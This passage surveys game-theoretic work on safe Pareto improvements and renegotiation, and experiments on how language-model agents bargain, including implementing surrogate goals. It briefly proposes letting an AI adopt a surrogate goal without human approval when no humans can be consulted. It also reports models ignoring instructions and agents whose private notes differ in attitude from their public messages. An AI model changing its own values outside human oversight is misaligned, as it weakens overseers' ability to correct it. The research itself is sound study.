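The main theorem of DiGiovanni and colleagues assumes that each player chooses the best program given its beliefs about the other side, and that these programs would leave at least one player below its Pareto meet minimum. Each player then expects to do at least as well after adding the deals described above, and if both add them, both get at least their minimum. This holds even if the players are wrong about what the other side will demand. Rabin had found the same guarantee for players who talk before a game, but only if they know each other's strategies.

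The theorem needs four main assumptions:

- Each player is certain that a program which never renegotiates will respond to a renegotiation program as it would to that program's default.
- Each player is certain that if it adds these deals, the other side won't withdraw any deal it would otherwise have offered.
- If the programs add only deals that are at least as good for both players as the one the selection rule would have picked, the rule's new choice is also at least as good for both.
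- The players can reach intermediate outcomes, for example by drawing lots.

Under these assumptions, adding the deals can't hurt player 1. If player 2's program offers none of them, nothing changes. If it offers some, the players reach an outcome at least as good for both as the one they would have reached otherwise.

The value of the guarantee depends on how bad a clash is compared with conceding everything. The table applies the guarantee to four disputes, assuming that the players can draw lots.

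| Dispute | Payoffs after a clash | Guaranteed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint project | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Joint project with threats on both sides | −5, −4 | 4, 0 |
| Asymmetric concert game | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Dividing $12, with nothing for either side if talks fail | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the concert game, the guarantee gives each player what it would have got by giving way. In an ordinary dispute over money, the guarantee adds nothing, because a player that concedes everything does no better than it would with no deal. The guarantee matters most when the players can do each other serious damage.

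It also does little for player 2 in the joint project without threats. Player 2 gets 0 from both (4, 0) and a clash, so it has no reason of its own to offer (4, 0). The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that a player who expects the same payoff either way will offer the larger set. A principal that resented being left with nothing might not offer the larger set.

### Why the guarantee stops there

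Player 1 could try to improve the odds of an agreement by also offering deals that are better for player 2, such as (8, 3). But suppose player 2's program would otherwise have accepted (11, 0.75). Once player 1 offers (8, 3), player 2's principal has a reason to withdraw (11, 0.75), which would leave player 1 with 8 instead of 11. The proof requires player 1 to be certain that the other side won't respond by withdrawing deals, and player 1 can no longer be certain of that.

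The deals from (4, 0) to (12, 0) are safer to offer because none of them gives player 2 more than it would get by conceding everything. Yudkowsky's lists of fallback deals rest on a similar idea.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the players can't ensure a better result just by renegotiating many times, even if every round makes both of them better off. Suppose player 1 believes that player 2's program will gradually raise its offer until player 1 can have 11.9. Player 1 then concedes only the 0.075 which that deal requires. Player 2 believes that it can eventually have 5.925, so it concedes only 4.1. After the last round, player 1 has 4.1 and player 2 has 0.075. The same can happen with any number of rounds and with concessions as small as we like, even if the players' beliefs meet all the theorem's assumptions.

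This is a worst case. Players who are less optimistic about each other's concessions would offer more and could reach the frontier, but the theorem can't guarantee this without further assumptions about their beliefs.

### Doubts about the assumptions

The second assumption turned out to be the weakest. DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with noticing that the published program, Algorithm 2, adds its fallback deals for any partner that uses the same kind of program, however little that partner offers in return. Suppose player 1's program would have offered to settle a clash at the egalitarian deal, where it gets 5.14. If player 2's program will fall back to (4, 0) anyway, player 1 can withdraw that offer and hold out for 7.2. Because the fallback still gives player 1 4, holding out risks losing only 1.14 instead of 5.14.

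The proposed repair is to make the fallback conditional, so that player 2's program adds its deals only if player 1's program has not bargained harder because of them. Player 1 would then lose the fallback by holding out, so player 2 would have less reason to expect player 1 to hold out. DiGiovanni thinks this repair looks straightforward but has not yet confirmed that it works formally. In July 2026 the researchers also softened their claims about how plausible the assumptions are, and now call the assumptions about beliefs arguably strong.

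A conditional fallback may not deter an agent from demanding more if the agent looks only at broad features of its partner's program. The agent might avoid reading the details for fear that a partner could exploit its responses to them. It could still notice whether a partner uses SPIs at all and demand more from every partner that does, without ever learning that the partner had made the fallback conditional on restraint.

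The theorem also assumes that the principals submit their programs without seeing each other's choices. An agent that moves first might announce its commitment to influence the other side's. Its decision to renegotiate could also reveal private information, such as how much it fears a conflict. DiGiovanni reports that, in unpublished work, the core of the argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitments, but he regards the question as open.

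Finally, each program has to verify what the other would have done in situations that never arise. Otherwise, player 2 can't tell whether player 1 demanded 7.2 because of the fallback or would have demanded it anyway. Surrogate goals might make this easier. If a principal gave its agent a surrogate goal and let the agent do all the bargaining, the other side would only have to check that the goal was real and that the principal hadn't intervened.

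### Demands that anticipate a softer conflict

Even a program that treats every partner alike may have been written in the expectation that an SPI would make conflict less harmful. It would then have participation independence but not foreknowledge independence, like the agent that demands 60% from every partner but would have demanded 50% without the prospect of an SPI.

Renegotiation programs automatically have participation independence, because the principals choose them independently and each program makes the same demands as its default. A partner that joins is therefore never in a weaker position than if it had refused.

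But the programs can lack foreknowledge independence, as the joint project shows. If player 1 expects a clash to end at (0, 0), it must be more than 71.4% sure that player 2 will concede before it demands 7.2 instead of conceding to the egalitarian deal. If it expects a clash to end at (4, 0), the threshold falls to 35.7%. Player 2's threshold stays at 70% because it gets 0 from a clash either way. So player 2 loses nothing by joining once player 1 has chosen its demand, but it may already have lost a lot because player 1 expected it to join.

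Critics of SPIs have made the same point with a story about caravans and bandits. A merchant promises that the caravans will respond to unarmed bandits exactly as they would to armed ones, so that the bandits can leave their weapons at home. Against armed bandits, a caravan gets 3 by giving in and −2 by resisting. Against unarmed ones, it gets 4 by giving in and 9 by resisting. Once more than half of the bandits come unarmed, the merchant does better by ordering every caravan to resist. The caravans still treat all bandits alike, so the merchant has kept the promise, but the bandits now have a reason to arm themselves again.

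The merchant could make a stronger promise, to resist only as often as the caravans would have if unarmed robbery had never been an option. But it would be hard to prove how often that was, particularly after everyone had known about the arrangement for years. Oesterheld thinks the problem is manageable when the dispute is isolated or when an agent makes all its later decisions with its new goals. For example, two parties could sign contracts to pay their lawyers according to the payoffs of the substitute game. A lawyer would then bargain as if conflict were still harmful, even if the client begged the lawyer not to give in. The clients might still be tempted to hire more aggressive lawyers, though Oesterheld doubts that they could easily tell which lawyers are more aggressive.

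DiGiovanni finds participation independence simpler to justify, because it ensures that a partner doesn't weaken its position by joining. He is less sure what the exact argument for foreknowledge independence is. Its main attraction is that adding an SPI to an AI system would not change the system's demands, and so would not make conflict more likely with systems that refuse to use SPIs.

### How early decisions could rule out SPIs

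DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without outside encouragement, but that earlier decisions by people or AI systems could prevent this. He calls this *lock-out*, and distinguishes decisions that remove an agent's ability to use an SPI from decisions that remove the other side's reason to agree to one.

A crude commitment can prevent an agent from choosing a safe Pareto improvement. Suppose player 2's principal, to protect its agent from unfair demands, has permanently bound it to reject any outcome worth less than 4.5 to player 2. The agent then can't replace a clash at (−5, −4) with (4, 0). An exception for outcomes that replace a clash would have allowed this, but the principal would still have to keep the exception from encouraging larger demands.

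Safety rules could have the same effect. DiGiovanni imagines developers who prohibit an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests allowing a change if it only adds a surrogate goal and the AI can't consult any humans. He thinks this exception would add very little risk of misalignment, but the AI would have to judge correctly whether both conditions hold.

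The order in which a developer makes decisions can remove the other side's reason to agree to a safe Pareto improvement. If partners insist on foreknowledge independence, they may refuse one with a developer that decided how hard its AI would bargain before giving it a surrogate goal.

Moving early could also matter if it is harder to give agents a reason to use SPIs when one side commits first. A developer that waited for the theory to be settled might find that another system had already committed. But a hasty commitment could be incompatible with an SPI that researchers discover later. DiGiovanni therefore asks AI companies to preserve the option of using SPIs where this takes little effort, rather than to adopt a particular SPI now.

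## How do language-model agents bargain, and can safer bargaining be built into them?

The agents in the 2021 experiments learned to bargain from rewards alone. A language model also has habits from human writing and from its developer's later training, so it may favour certain kinds of deal even if nobody has given it a fairness principle. Recent experiments have measured some of these habits, and one also gave language models surrogate goals, which draw threats away from what the principal cares about.

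### Even trades and generous ones

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each color. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everybody, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for a chip of any other color. The players took turns proposing trades, and the researchers paid each person their gains from one of two games. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of three language models, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested groups of three programs written for this game, which narrowed down the other players' values each time somebody accepted or refused a trade.

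With three colors, GPT-4o captured 62% of the largest possible gain and people captured 59%. People mostly asked for about as many chips as they offered, while the language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes as many as five chips for one, and the other models in the group usually accepted. The special-purpose programs asked for more than they offered. Their partners often refused, yet these groups did best, capturing 74% to 80% across the versions of the game. Gemini 1.5 Pro captured only 42% to 45%.

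Trading chips one for one can split the gains unevenly. Suppose two players both value green chips at $0.50, but one values blue chips at $0.20 and the other at $0.90. If the first player trades a blue chip for a green one, the first gains $0.30 and the second gains $0.40. If the second player valued blue at only $0.55, it would gain just $0.05. The players couldn't equalize gains because they didn't know each other's values, but they could all count chips. Roth's lottery players likewise tended towards equal numbers of tickets when they lacked information about the prizes.

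The language models' generosity is harder to interpret. Qian and colleagues suggest that it comes partly from training on cooperative conversations, but they couldn't test this. In a group of copies, a generous player loses little overall, because it makes three of the nine proposals and receives generous offers in the other six. A partner that wasn't generous in return could take advantage of it. The researchers never mixed people, language models and programs in one group, so the experiment doesn't show how much a generous model would lose to a tougher bargainer. Both language models also date from May 2024.

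### Equal splits as a shortcut

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested newer models in a game that resembles the Nash demand game with a conversation beforehand. Two agents share a stock of resources such as wood and stone, and each has private projects that need particular mixes of them. Each agent can send up to five messages before they decide separately what to buy. If their combined requests for any resource exceed the stock, both get nothing for that round. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games, with copies of themselves and with each other.

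In 12.5% of rounds, both agents asked for the same amount of a shared resource. In 48.8% of those rounds, they earned less in total than they could have. Yao and colleagues call this "perfunctory fairness" because the agents split the resource equally without finding out what each needed. Sonnet split equally most often, in 15.9% of rounds, and GPT-5 mini least often, in 10.7%.

The 48.8% is close to the average over all the pairings, in which the agents missed the best total in about 48% of rounds, so equal splits did no worse than the agents' other choices. The best total is a utilitarian standard, and someone who cares about equality might accept a lower one. But equal amounts of wood don't give equal rewards when the projects differ, so these splits didn't achieve equality of rewards either.

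A test in which Qwen and GPT-5 mini could see each other's projects from the start gives better evidence that the equal split was a shortcut. Wasteful equal splits fell from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%, but a model that valued equal amounts for their own sake would have kept choosing them. The extra information didn't help the agents find the best total, which they reached in 50.0% of rounds, compared with 52.9% without it. They were also more likely to repeat an allocation that they could have improved.

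The agents also rarely took turns. Yao and colleagues designed the games so that the best total could favor either agent, which means that two agents with conflicting projects could alternate, much as the concert-goers could go to Bach one week and Stravinsky the next. When the projects stayed the same from round to round, the higher earner changed between consecutive rounds only 16.3% of the time, and just 2.2% of the time did the agents alternate through all four rounds. (A third of the games had fully compatible projects, so those agents had less need to take turns.)

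### Easy deals, poor deals

In *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), buyers and sellers negotiate price together with other terms, such as delivery speed or the length of a lease, as they would in real contracts. Changing the price only moves money from one side to the other, but changing another term can create value if one side cares about it more than the other does. Suppose a tenant would pay $30 for a longer lease that costs the landlord $10. Agreeing to the longer lease creates $20 of value, and the price determines how they split it.

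The benchmark, AgenticPay, has 160 such tasks. The researchers had each of five models play both sides. The models nearly always reached a deal. Negotiations ran out of time in 0.6% of tasks for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 8.2% for the open-weight model InternVL3-38B. On average, negotiations lasted between three and seven rounds. But the average deal produced only 57% to 67% of the largest possible joint gain, depending on the model.

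Liu and colleagues counted a deal as both efficient and fair if it came close to the largest joint gain and the product of the two sides' shares was at least 0.20. For a fully efficient deal, this allows any split up to about 72% to 28%. Even by this loose standard, no model met both conditions in more than 8.9% of its deals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the largest joint gain in 21.2% of its deals, but met both conditions in only 8.5%. GPT-5.4 came close to the largest joint gain less often, in 14.5% of its deals, but met both conditions in 8.1%.

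These results don't show which fairness principle a model follows. Because the two sides can share the money freely, three of the four standard principles lead to the same deal, an equal split of the largest joint gain, and any split of that gain satisfies the utilitarian principle. A deal that loses a third of the possible gain satisfies none of the four. The low scores therefore show that the models were poor at finding trade-offs and often let one side take much more than the other. The high rate of agreement may not carry over to agents with different ideas of fairness, because a model that bargains with its own copy is unlikely to encounter an unfamiliar one.

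### Agreeing without talking

Two agents that can't talk have to rely on focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Two players succeed if they choose the same answer. Models from one family coordinated considerably better than a mixture of Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models, which come from three developers.

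The models didn't always choose the answer that stood out to people. When the options were 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people trying to guess each other's answer mostly chose 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Longer reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then picked the first option, although the researchers had shuffled the order. Instructing the models to choose the option with the most cultural relevance to people raised their performance to the human level or above.

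In these questions, the players don't care which answer they agree on. The same researchers also tested a game with a conflict of interest, the Bargaining Table. Two players, blue and orange, each have a position on a nine-by-nine board scattered with disks of different values. Without talking, each player assigns every disk to itself or to the other player. If they agree about a disk, the player they chose gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. With five disks, there are 32 ways to assign them without a dispute. The players rank these differently, so this is a bargaining problem.

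Aharon and colleagues matched OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models against the recorded choices of 93 students from an earlier study. The table gives average payoffs for different kinds of blue player paired with a human orange player. The cooperative program assigns each disk to the nearer player, the greedy program claims every disk, and the adaptive program learned from other students' choices how to maximize its own payoff.

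| Blue player | Blue's payoff | Human's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy program | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Adaptive program | 36.1 | 16.0 | 52.1 |
| Cooperative program | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Human | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |

GPT-oss plays much like the cooperative program. GPT-oss and its human partner disagreed about disks worth roughly 30% of the total, compared with 36% for two people and 26% for the cooperative program and a person. We calculated these percentages using the losses of two greedy programs, which disagree about every disk and each lose 20.8, so the disks must be worth 104 in total.

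The greedy program earned the most for itself because a recorded student can't respond to it. Choosing between greed and cooperation is therefore like choosing between a rigid and a flexible agent in the concert game, where insisting helps only against a partner that gives way. GPT-oss's success also depends on both players seeing the distances on the board, which suggest who should have each disk. Most negotiations over money have no such cue.

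### When the two sides differ

In 2021 experiments, agents generally did worse with partners from separate training runs. Yao and colleagues found the opposite for language models when the conflict between projects was greatest. Sonnet and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8% of the best total, compared with 63.7% for two copies of Sonnet and 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. The mixed pair did better because it asked for too much in 10.6% of rounds, compared with 30.0% for the Sonnet copies and 22.7% for the GPT-5 mini copies. It didn't find the best total more often than the GPT-5 mini copies did.

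Yao and colleagues suggest that agents can benefit from behaving differently from each other when their interests conflict. Sonnet accepted 44% of explicit proposals and GPT-5 mini only 21%, so the pair may have avoided conflict because Sonnet gave way when GPT-5 mini insisted. If so, this left Sonnet somewhat worse off. When there was less conflict, skill mattered more, and GPT-5 mini did worse with Qwen than with a copy of itself.

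Many of the rounds failed for reasons unrelated to fairness. The researchers used a language model to label the conversations, and it classified 41.7% of the rounds where the agents asked for too much as cases where they had abandoned an agreement. In some of these, an agent proposed a split, its partner accepted, and the agent then recalculated its purchases without regard to the agreement, which can happen even when both agents agree about what is fair.

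Instructions may also change an agent's behavior less than its principal would expect. GPT-oss-120B still cooperated when Aharon and colleagues told it to be greedy on the Bargaining Table. It earned 27.3 and its human partner 31.5, compared with 28.5 and 32.0 without that instruction. The scripted greedy program earned 37.5 and left the human with a loss.

Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, varied instructions more systematically. They told each agent either to get as much road as possible for its own side or to consider the needs of both sides. The two agents, both running on Google's Gemma3-12B, bargain over road space, one for autonomous vehicles and one for human drivers. In each round, both agents claim a share of the road, and they have a deal once the shares add up to no more than 100%. After five rounds without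 a deal, each side gets a share in proportion to its traffic, with about a third of the value lost to delay.

The agents agreed in 750 of 1,080 trials (69.4%). They generally agreed more often when at least one had the fair instruction than when both had the aggressive one. In every trial where talks broke down, one agent had at some point dismissed or pressured the other, and the other had raised its claim. This escalation occurred in only 2.7% of the trials that ended in a deal. Zhou and colleagues caution that these patterns don't establish what caused the breakdowns.

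An instruction to be fair doesn't specify which division is fair. If three quarters of the vehicles are autonomous, their agent could claim 75% of the road in proportion to traffic, while the other agent could claim 50% as an equal share. Both would be following the instruction, but their claims would be incompatible. This conflict doesn't seem to explain most of the breakdowns, because agreement was less common when the two sides had equal traffic, and both rules then give each side half the road.

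Each driving agent also wrote a private note before its public message. The attitude in the note matched the attitude in the message in only 44.5% of turns, although the private and public claims were often identical. This mismatch in attitude could make it harder for a norm-adaptive agent to tell whether a partner is greedy or has a different idea of fairness. The partner's claims over several rounds may be better evidence than its tone.

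### Skill, aggressiveness or principle?

None of the five experiments tests a clash between defensible fairness principles.

| Experiment | Who met whom | Instructions about fairness | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Players of the same kind | None | Trading habits and skill |
| Yao and colleagues | Copies, and models from three developers | None | Finding a joint plan and keeping to it |
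| Liu and colleagues | Copies | None | Finding trade-offs |
| Aharon and colleagues, Bargaining Table | A model and recorded people | Greedy or cooperative in some versions | Shared focal points |
| Zhou and colleagues | Copies | Fair or aggressive | Aggressiveness |

The study by Yao and colleagues most closely resembles a negotiation between two companies' agents, but neither side had a principle of fairness to defend. Zhou and colleagues gave the two sides different aims, but an agent that aims for as much road as possible is pursuing only its own interest, not a view of what is fair.

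A direct test could use something like the joint project, with payoffs that both agents know. One developer's model would follow the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle as player 1, and another developer's model would follow the egalitarian principle as player 2. The same two models would also need to play with a shared principle, because otherwise a failure might only mean that they communicate badly. Researchers would have to check that the models followed their instructions, since GPT-oss barely changed its behavior when told to be greedy.

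### Threatening to burn money

A safeguard can make failure less harmful even if nobody knows why agents fail. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested one such safeguard, surrogate goals, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, and knew of no earlier experiment on surrogate goals in language models. They wanted a model to respond to someone's threat to burn their own money exactly as it would to a threat against its user.

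GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios, which the researchers filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants David, who owns a restaurant, to pay for a listing in its directory. The company's ordinary threat is to spend a certain sum spreading damaging rumors about the restaurant. Its surrogate threat is to burn the same sum. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money baking pineapple pizzas. The model has to decide whether to give in.

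The researchers had to adjust the models' ordinary behavior before testing them. Some models never gave in to threats, so they would have reacted identically to threats to spread rumors and threats to burn money, even without a surrogate goal. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The standard prompt therefore told the models to act for the user, ignore threats that wouldn't hurt the user, and give in when refusing would be far worse than giving in.

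### Why the reactions must match in both directions

Suppose David's payment is worth $500 to the company, spreading rumors or burning money would cost it $100, and it always carries out its threat if David's agent refuses. If the agent gives in with probability p, the company expects to gain

500p − 100(1 − p)

Threatening is worthwhile if p is above one sixth.

If the agent gives in to threats of rumors 20% of the time but to threats to burn money only 15% of the time, threatening rumors earns the company $20 on average and threatening to burn money loses it $10. The company will therefore threaten rumors, and the surrogate goal won't protect David. This could easily happen, because burning the money won't hurt anyone the agent works for, and a model's decisions can reflect that.

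The opposite error is also harmful. If the agent gives in to threats to spread rumors 15% of the time and to threats to burn money 20% of the time, the company may find it worthwhile to threaten to burn money even though threatening to spread rumors isn't. The company would have left David alone without the surrogate goal, but now it threatens to burn money, and David pays $500 in one case out of five.

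If both probabilities are 20%, the company gains the same from either threat, so it could still choose the rumors. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a principal could break the tie by making its agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. They didn't do this, because a company that overlooked the surrogate goal would then face a firmer agent than the principal wanted and carry out more of its ordinary threats. For the same reason, the agent should react to ordinary threats as it did before it had a surrogate goal.

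The main measure was therefore the squared difference between the model's probability of giving in to the surrogate threat once it has the surrogate goal and its probability of giving in to the matching ordinary threat before it had that goal. Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from canceling out. If a model gives in 10 percentage points too often in half the scenarios and 10 points too rarely in the rest, its average difference is zero but its average squared difference is 0.01.

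The researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat, so the observed rates of giving in could differ by chance. If a model had a 50% chance of giving in to each threat, the two rates would typically differ by about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted the difference expected from chance. The resulting estimate can be negative, which means that they couldn't detect a real difference.

### Four ways to add the goal

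Oesterheld and colleagues compared four methods:

1. **Prompting.** A single prompt explains surrogate goals, asks the model to adopt this one, and gives examples of how to recognize the different kinds of threat.
2. **Fine-tuning.** Additional training teaches the model to answer each surrogate threat as it would have answered the matching ordinary threat.
3. **Three separate steps.** A program calls the model up to three times, each time with a fresh context. The model first decides whether somebody is threatening to burn their own money. If so, it rewrites the threat as an ordinary one. It then answers the rewritten version without seeing the original.
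4. **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, except that a fine-tuned model does the rewriting.

If the model detects and rewrites the threat perfectly, the three-step method guarantees that it reacts to a threat to burn money as it would to a threat to spread rumors, because it sees only the rumor threat when it decides. A single prompt can't guarantee this, since it also contains the explanation of surrogate goals, which the model sees when it decides.

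The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, with 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. In the version that worked best, the researchers collected the model's own answers to the ordinary threats and trained it to give the same answers to the surrogate ones. The training answers were therefore about rumors even though the surrogate threat was to burn money, and the researchers were surprised at how well this worked. Training on answers from GPT-4, a stronger model, worked less well. For that version, the researchers also had to discard some answers so that the rate of giving in to a surrogate threat matched GPT-3.5's rate for the ordinary threat, for example two times out of ten.

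### Results and side effects

Fine-tuning produced the closest match. The three-step method was nearly as close, and the simple prompt was much worse than both. This ranking held across the language models tested. GPT-3.5 worked poorly with the three-step method because it often refused to rewrite threats, so it gave usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

A surrogate goal should change only how an agent responds to surrogate threats, so an agent shouldn't spend its user's money to stop strangers from burning their own. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which nobody was making a threat but the model could prevent money from being burned. One worry was that an agent would campaign against an art installation because it involved burning banknotes.

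| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Reaction to ordinary threats | Typical change when money burns without a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | Changed noticeably | Just over 5 points, or more than 10 if the model can't reason first |
| Fine-tuning | Closest | No detectable change | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | No detectable change | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

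Fine-tuning and the three-step method also kept the models from giving in to more pointless threats, while the simple prompt had inconsistent effects. On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, only the simple prompt caused large drops in scores, and only for some models. Claude 3 Opus did much worse with it, mostly because it refused to answer more often. GPT-4's scores didn't fall, but the prompt made it refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about its goals and personality.

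Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step method overall, because it matched ordinary reactions almost as well as fine-tuning did and had the fewest side effects. If the first step finds no surrogate threat, the model answers the original text as it would have without a surrogate goal.

### From scenarios to real opponents

The experiment shows that a language model can react to a harmless threat much as it reacts to a harmful one, but not that opponents would switch to the harmless threat. Nobody played the threatener, and every scenario supplied a surrogate threat that cost exactly as much as the ordinary one. A real opponent would have to notice the surrogate goal, believe in it and find burning money at least as convenient as doing harm.

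Convincing the other side may be the harder part, because the user has an obvious reason to claim that the agent cares about burned money when it doesn't. The user could show the other side the program that runs the three steps, whereas a fine-tuned model's surrogate goal is in its weights, where an outsider can't easily read it. But showing the program only helps if the other side can verify that the agent is using it.

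Real disputes also offer more choices than giving in or refusing. If the company threatened David with rumors, he could prepare an advertising campaign to repair his reputation. A threat to burn money has no equivalent response, so it isn't clear how the agent should translate the campaign. As with Alice's relatives, other people complicate the translation, because rumors about the restaurant might draw its suppliers into the dispute and burning money would not.

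The models are also old. The researchers did their fine-tuning in April 2024, and newer models may follow a simple prompt more faithfully or refuse different requests. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests let other agents bargain with the protected agent and measure how much they can extract with each kind of threat. Such tests would also show whether opponents exploit small mismatches that an average over 101 scenarios can hide.
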